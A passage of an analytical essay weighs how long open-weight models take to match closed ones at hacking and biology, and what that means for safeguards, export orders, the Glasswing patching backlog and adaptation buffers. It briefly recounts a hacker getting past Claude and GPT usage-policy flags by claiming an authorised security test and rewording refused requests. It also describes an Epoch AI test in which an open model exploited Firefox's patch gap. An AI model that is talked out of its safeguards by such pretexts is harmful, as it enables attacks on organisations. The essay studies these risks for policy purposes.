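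chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λS) × τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's model, τ is the date of the developer's own public release, but a rival's open-weight model also ends the window. The table uses a window of 0.4 years, or just under five months, which is near the low end of UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking. It also shows the effect of a longer window, with λS at 0.95.

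| Average time to deploy protection | Window of 0.4 years | Window of 0.8 years | No closing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (μ = 4) | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| About 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 54% | 68% | 72% |
| 1 year (μ = 1) | 28% | 41% | 51% |

If defenders take a year to deploy, doubling the window raises their chance of success from 28% to 41%, while cutting deployment to three months raises it to 70%. Even a long window can be nearly worthless. If defenders take two years on average and attackers find substitutes in three months, defenders with a one-year window succeed 11% of the time, and a longer window hardly helps.

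### What would break the calculation

Commey's rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. The attackers' rate of 0.95 already includes the chance of a rival's release, so combining it with a closing date for that release counts the release twice. If open-weight models that match the closed one were the attackers' only route, the chance of a head start would rise from 70% to 80% for fast defenders and from 28% to 33% for slow ones.

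A constant rate also implies that some defenders finish almost immediately, however long the average deployment takes. Real organisations often need a minimum time to test and install a fix. If every deployment took exactly a year, none would finish within 0.4 years, so the chance would be zero instead of 28%. If every deployment took exactly three months, the chance would be 79% instead of 70%. Short windows are therefore worse for slow organisations than the formula suggests.

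The model treats the groups' waits as independent, but releasing open weights gives every group the same substitute on the same day. It also treats a substitute as either adequate or not. GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview at browser exploits and still fail at long intrusions, so an attacker may have a substitute for one stage of an attack but have to wait for one for the next stage.

If a typical deployment has a 70% chance of being protected before attackers get the capability, then across many organisations about three in ten, on average, will still be unprotected at that point, and attackers can look for those. Commey's formula also leaves out fixes that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders.

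Commey also uses the model to rank four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. With the illustrative values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, slightly ahead of immediate open release with safeguards, but this result depends heavily on the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of input values, open weights with safeguards ranked first 44% of the time, the defender-first window 31%, controlled access 18%, and open weights with almost no safeguards 7%. Controlled access ranked first 8% of the time with narrower input ranges and 32% with wider ones. Commey chose these ranges, so the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. The assumed benefits of open release affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly attackers found substitutes.

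### The claim that a short lag makes safeguards futile

Many security experts think that restricting the best models achieves little because others will soon match them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for anyone being able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. According to *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard, expected other models to match Mythos and Fable within months, and open ones slightly later. Anthropic's Logan Graham said in April 2026 that the world should prepare for such capabilities to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months, but GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's browser exploits in under five months.

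These forecasts about L are mostly reasonable, but a small L makes the averted harm small, not zero. Six months of protection against $1 billion of yearly damage would be worth having if the safeguards cost less than the damage they averted.

Uren's main example is better evidence that s was low. A hacker in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. He told the models he was doing an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Safeguards that stop almost nothing have almost no value, however long the lag is. But both models came out before the stricter filters on Fable 5, so the case doesn't show that those filters would fail.

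Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner) that falling training costs make it very hard to stop any fixed level of capability from spreading. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking until anyone with a large plot of land would have to be watched. Her argument is convincing against withholding a capability forever, but it doesn't count against delaying its spread.

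### The June 2026 order as a test

The US order against Anthropic soon seemed to illustrate the futility argument. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed the department's role to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the letter.

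Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to its subscribers the next day and published the weights on 16 June. By 17 June, nine companies were offering the model through one marketplace, so users didn't need their own hardware (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Anyone could use a strong Chinese model within a week of the government taking away America's strongest public one.

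But CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, and the order did not cover Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.2 was not a substitute for what the order restricted. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, released later that summer, also trailed the best closed models at writing exploits. The lag in the most dangerous abilities therefore lasted months after the order.

The futility argument does hold for the behaviour that triggered the order. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, which SC Media describes as open-source. L was already zero for that task, so withdrawing Fable 5 averted no harm from it.

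Rival closed models also weakened the order, because restricting one company delays only the attackers who can't get what they need from another. While the order was in force, OpenAI made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that this model beat Mythos 5 on important benchmarks.

The order's short duration limited its value more than GLM-5.2 did. According to Anthropic, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The public was without Fable 5 for 19 days. Fable 5 also had strong filters already, so the order could prevent only misuse that would have got past them. If the model would have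 caused $1 billion of damage a year without filters, and the filters stopped 90% of it, withdrawing the model for 19 days prevented about $5 million of damage.

The episode is therefore a poor test of whether safeguards are worth having. The model already had safeguards before the extra restriction, and nobody measured whether attacks fell while it was offline.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner proposes preparing for a capability's spread instead of trying to withhold it forever. She calls the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for adaptation, which it defines as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. It argues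 that controlling the spread gets harder as more developers build advanced models.

The buffer can be longer than the lag because it starts when someone can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before a closed model with that capability comes out. Suppose tests show in January that a dangerous capability is coming, a closed model has it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in October. The lag is five months, but the buffer is nine. Toner therefore supports better forecasting as well as limited efforts to slow the spread, and she considers the current delay before open release useful.

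She suggests, for example, using the time to train the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, build new security tools with the best models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing broader vaccines. She offers these as sketches, not expert recommendations.

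Some defensive measures fit a short lag much better than others. A software company might fix a batch of flaws in five months, but nobody will develop a universal flu vaccine in that time. For slow work, most of the buffer has to come from early warning. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, after OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving such help.

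Safeguards avert some harm during the lag even if defenders do nothing, so supporters of adaptation who treat unused delay as worthless go too far. In the example at the start of this section, a delay that defenders don't use still yields the $400 million. But it doesn't yield the $600 million, and attackers face the same weak defences six months later.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Several dangerous capabilities could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no lag, since the weights would already be public. A better harness has already had a similar effect in bug-finding experiments.

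### Users who don't switch

The simple formula assumes the benefit ends when open-weight models catch up, but safeguards still stop people who never switch to those models. If half of the refused users stay with the closed model, the safeguards in the running example still prevent $400 million in harm each year, which equals the total benefit of the six-month lag.

That figure is probably too high, because the people who don't switch are likely to be the least dangerous. Suppose skilled groups cause 70% of the damage and all switch after a refusal, while opportunists cause the other 30% and only half of them switch. The safeguards would then avert $120 million in damage a year. The benefit would shrink further if criminals started selling easy access to models that don't refuse requests.

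In Commey's results, the case for controlled access also depends heavily on how much misuse is opportunistic. Controlled access was the best policy in only 2.5% of combinations in the quarter of the tested range with the least opportunistic misuse, compared with 38% in the quarter with the most. Once good open weights exist, refusals will probably do little to stop foreign intelligence services, but they may still reduce misuse by teenagers and petty criminals for years.

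### Whether to limit open releases

If open-weight models end the protection that safeguards on closed models provide, governments could try to delay their release. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". In the running example, each extra month of lag averts about $67 million in harm. A limit on open release would be worthwhile if the lost research, competition and defensive work cost less than that for each month of delay.

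*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, argues that forecasts of AI risk often ignore how open models undo the defences around closed ones. Its author does not support regulating open models today, but sees no good plan for dealing with the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, had replied to an earlier version of this argument that by the time an open model could help terrorists build a weapon, much stronger closed systems would probably detect the plot or contain the damage. The essay objects that this would require surveillance on a scale that no country could set up in time. Even a large lead would not help if governments had not yet started using the stronger systems.

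Limits on release also become harder to enforce as the cost of training a capable model falls. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical material inspectors can track. Model weights are harder to track because they are files that anyone can copy. A delay of some months by the few leading developers is much more practical than a permanent ban. It would be most useful where defenders are slow and a single attack could do enormous damage, as in biology.

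Withholding a model doesn't take the capability away from a hostile state that already has an equally good one. In Commey's model, release is then better if its yearly benefits to defenders and other users, minus the harm from extra opportunistic misuse, exceed the discount rate times the one-time cost of losing control of the weights. At a discount rate of 0.35, a one-time cost of $1 billion would require net benefits of more than $350 million a year. Withholding the model could still be right if the irreversible loss were much larger than $1 billion.

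### Whether restriction mainly hurts defenders

Two days after the June order, security leaders sent the government an open letter asking it to restore the models. Nearly 150 had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the order set a precedent against defensive research with American models. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, had seen Amazon's findings and said the prompts supported defensive work. She also thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

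Saxe also objected to the order and wanted policy to focus on getting AI to defenders, even if attackers sometimes got access to closed models as a result.

The letter also described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If weaker models are nearly as useful, attackers and defenders both lose little when the government withdraws the best one. SC Media reports that Zack Korman, co-founder of a security start-up, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. He also noted that most defenders had never had access to Mythos.

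The two claims are compatible if defenders find it harder to switch than attackers do. In Commey's terms, λS would then be greater than λD. Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, gave a reason why they might: policy binds defenders but not attackers. For example, a bank may forbid its staff to use a Chinese model or an unapproved host. The Hugging Face incident shows that at least one well-equipped defender could switch within hours, but nobody has measured the rate for defenders in general.

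Restrictions also differ in how much they hinder defenders. The June order cut off ordinary customers and vetted security teams alike, so it gave no one a head start. Anthropic's earlier restriction of Mythos Preview kept the model from the public but gave selected defenders four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. That protected the organisations in the programme and anyone who installed their fixes. It did not help organisations outside the programme, such as a small hospital, if they ran software that no participant had checked.

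## What defenders have done with the time

Defenders had about four and a half months to prepare between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August. They found flaws much faster than they could fix them. Some well-staffed companies kept up, but most of the reported flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software were still unfixed when the weights came out.

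### Early access

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. By early June they had found more than 10,000, and Anthropic was expanding the programme (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and passed the results to their maintainers (Techzine). In October it merged Glasswing with another programme to create three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

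OpenAI's Daybreak programme likewise gives vetted defenders early access to its models. Glasswing is easier to judge because Anthropic publishes a running count of its open-source findings.

### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

The harshest assessment comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On those figures, they had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

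The ledger covers only Anthropic's open-source work, so its 217 fixes shouldn't be compared with the partners' 10,000 flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it leaves out whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. At least one partner, Mozilla, fixed flaws about as fast as it found them. It found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

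VulnCheck's figure is also too low for open-source software. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, including flaws whose maintainers never answered the report. The dashboard shows steady progress, but VulnCheck concluded that fixing had nearly stopped, because the ledger showed only 15 more fixes than in September. The table combines the dashboard's latest figures with earlier ones from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* and Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

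| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Fixes released | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Maintainers released roughly 100 fixes a month throughout. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 outstanding reports, though many of these will turn out to be false alarms or flaws too minor to fix. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in five of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

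### Why finding is faster than fixing

A model can search code continuously, but people still have to check the results, write the fixes and make sure that nothing else breaks. Anthropic pays six security firms to check findings before it reports them. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 94% as real. Only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many that it has confirmed.

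In October Anthropic launched a scanner that open-source projects can sign up for. The company's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human checking had become the bottleneck. Projects can now ask for unchecked reports, which arrive sooner but leave the checking to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were awaiting a decision. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high-severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Inflated ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first.

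KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning effort and checks every finding before reporting it. By its own count, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Checking probably helps, but 120 reports spread over 15 projects are also far easier to handle than thousands.

Slow reporting is risky because other people, including attackers, may find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that someone had already fixed before Anthropic reported them.

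A fix also protects only people who install it. Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine. If checking and reporting a flaw takes one month, writing the fix takes two and installing it takes three, the whole process takes six months. On that timeline, even a flaw that Mythos Preview found on its first day would have remained open in many places when GLM-5.3 came out.

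### The Firefox experiment

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because anyone who compares the old and new code can work out what was wrong. Users remain exposed until they receive the update, a period called the patch gap. In a study for Epoch AI, Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap in Firefox, which has about 200 million users.

GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attack, and the fastest attempt took 12.

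Preparation cost much more. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic environment, or more than $16,000 for each version attacked. That would put off a petty criminal but not an organised group, which could then attack later versions for about $1,000 each while its set-up kept working.

The researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without producing a working attack. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Firefox may have become harder to attack since the experiment, because the attacks on its most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw that Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

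Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update, users may wait seven days for the next. An attacker who needs two days to build an attack then has five days to use it, and longer against anyone who delays installing the update. Shipping the fix within a day would defeat that attacker, but not one who needs only 12 hours. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, as well as shipping them faster.

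Keeping source code closed offers only partial protection, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from Windows updates. Old flaws are also cheap to exploit. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the hosting company Donweb, reports that GLM-5.3 needed $20.40 of computing to attack a publicly known flaw in one of Anthropic's tests.

Early access can backfire if defenders speed up only the search for flaws. Finding more flaws leads to more published fixes, and each fix gives attackers a clue to a flaw they can exploit on systems that haven't been updated.

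### Lambert's prediction and his second thoughts

In April, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got a model like Mythos Preview, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos. Anthropic warned the same month that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe".

In early October, about six weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that even if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents as existing trends accelerated, but not a sudden jump in risk.

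A wave of critical flaws in popular software, which some people called "Black October", followed later that month, along with reports of more hacks. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it. He expected an expensive and disruptive change in how the industry maintains software, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to those who had warned of a period of instability without predicting collapse.

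The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release don't directly test Lambert's claim about April. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the flaws it had found were unpatched (Anthropic). By late August, Mozilla and other partners had had months to fix theirs, so an earlier leak could have done more damage. But open-source maintainers had fixed few of the reported flaws by then. If finding such flaws was enough for attackers to cause a disaster, they still had plenty to find in September. Lambert was probably right that a leak would not have caused immediate collapse, but "fine" was too strong.

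### Counting the harm

VulnCheck counted 93,450 newly published software flaws in 2026 by 9 November. Only two of the 442 it credited Anthropic with finding had been exploited in real attacks. This is mildly reassuring, but the count leaves out flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public, and developers had often fixed the flaws it includes before they were published.

Far more flaws were published in the first half of the year than a year earlier, but the number that attackers exploited did not grow (Open Source Security, 2026), so the share exploited fell. These figures predate GLM-5.3 and don't show whether attackers used AI, let alone an open-weight model.

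Donweb found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 as of 6 October. It also reports Lambert's observation that closed models appear in most documented attacks. But no provider keeps records of what a model does on an attacker's own computer. In *Dark models* (2026), Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that AI is making Chinese hacking harder to detect and punish.

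How much we can learn from a period without a catastrophic attack depends on what people had predicted. If GLM-5.3 created a 10% yearly chance of such an attack, the chance of seeing none in the first six weeks would still be about 99%, so six weeks without one is almost no evidence for or against the 10% estimate.

A prediction of many smaller attacks is easier to test, but only if investigators can identify the model used. Suppose GLM-5.3 caused 20 serious attacks a month, or 30 in six weeks. If investigators publicly traced an average of one in ten to the model within that time, the chance that they would trace none is 5%. If they traced an average of one in a hundred, the chance would be 74%. Attackers also need time to learn a new tool, and victims may take months to notice or disclose a break-in.

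Even Saxe, who called GLM-5.2 a security emergency in June, has since discussed in a ChinaTalk interview why AI has so far favoured defenders. The interview also covers how states could train open-weight models further for hacking. That work would take time and might never become public, which is another reason not to conclude much from a few quiet months.

### Biology needs a longer head start

Once a software fix is ready, a company can send it to millions of computers in a day. Most biological defences take much longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, almost 11 months later. That was the fastest vaccine development in history, and it drew on years of earlier research. Six months after the authorisation, most people in the world had not received a first dose.

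Open-weight models have caught up with closed ones in biology after three months to a year, depending on the test. Even a vaccine programme as fast as the one for Covid would finish in time only if the gap were towards the long end of that range. The programme would also need a known target, and defenders don't know which pathogen someone might choose.

Protective equipment doesn't depend on identifying the pathogen, but governments have to pay for it, store it and replace it for years without knowing when they will need it. The United States handed out much of its national stock of masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when Covid arrived.

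Screening DNA orders is the closest biological equivalent to patching software. Synthesis companies can install an updated screening tool fairly quickly, but finding and fixing a weakness can take much longer. Redesigned toxins passed screening in 2023, and the full study of the problem and its repair appeared only two years later. Getting every company to screen would probably require new laws in many countries.

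Unless governments start preparing well before a dangerous closed model appears, a six-month lag in biology will therefore mostly delay misuse without leaving them much better prepared for it.
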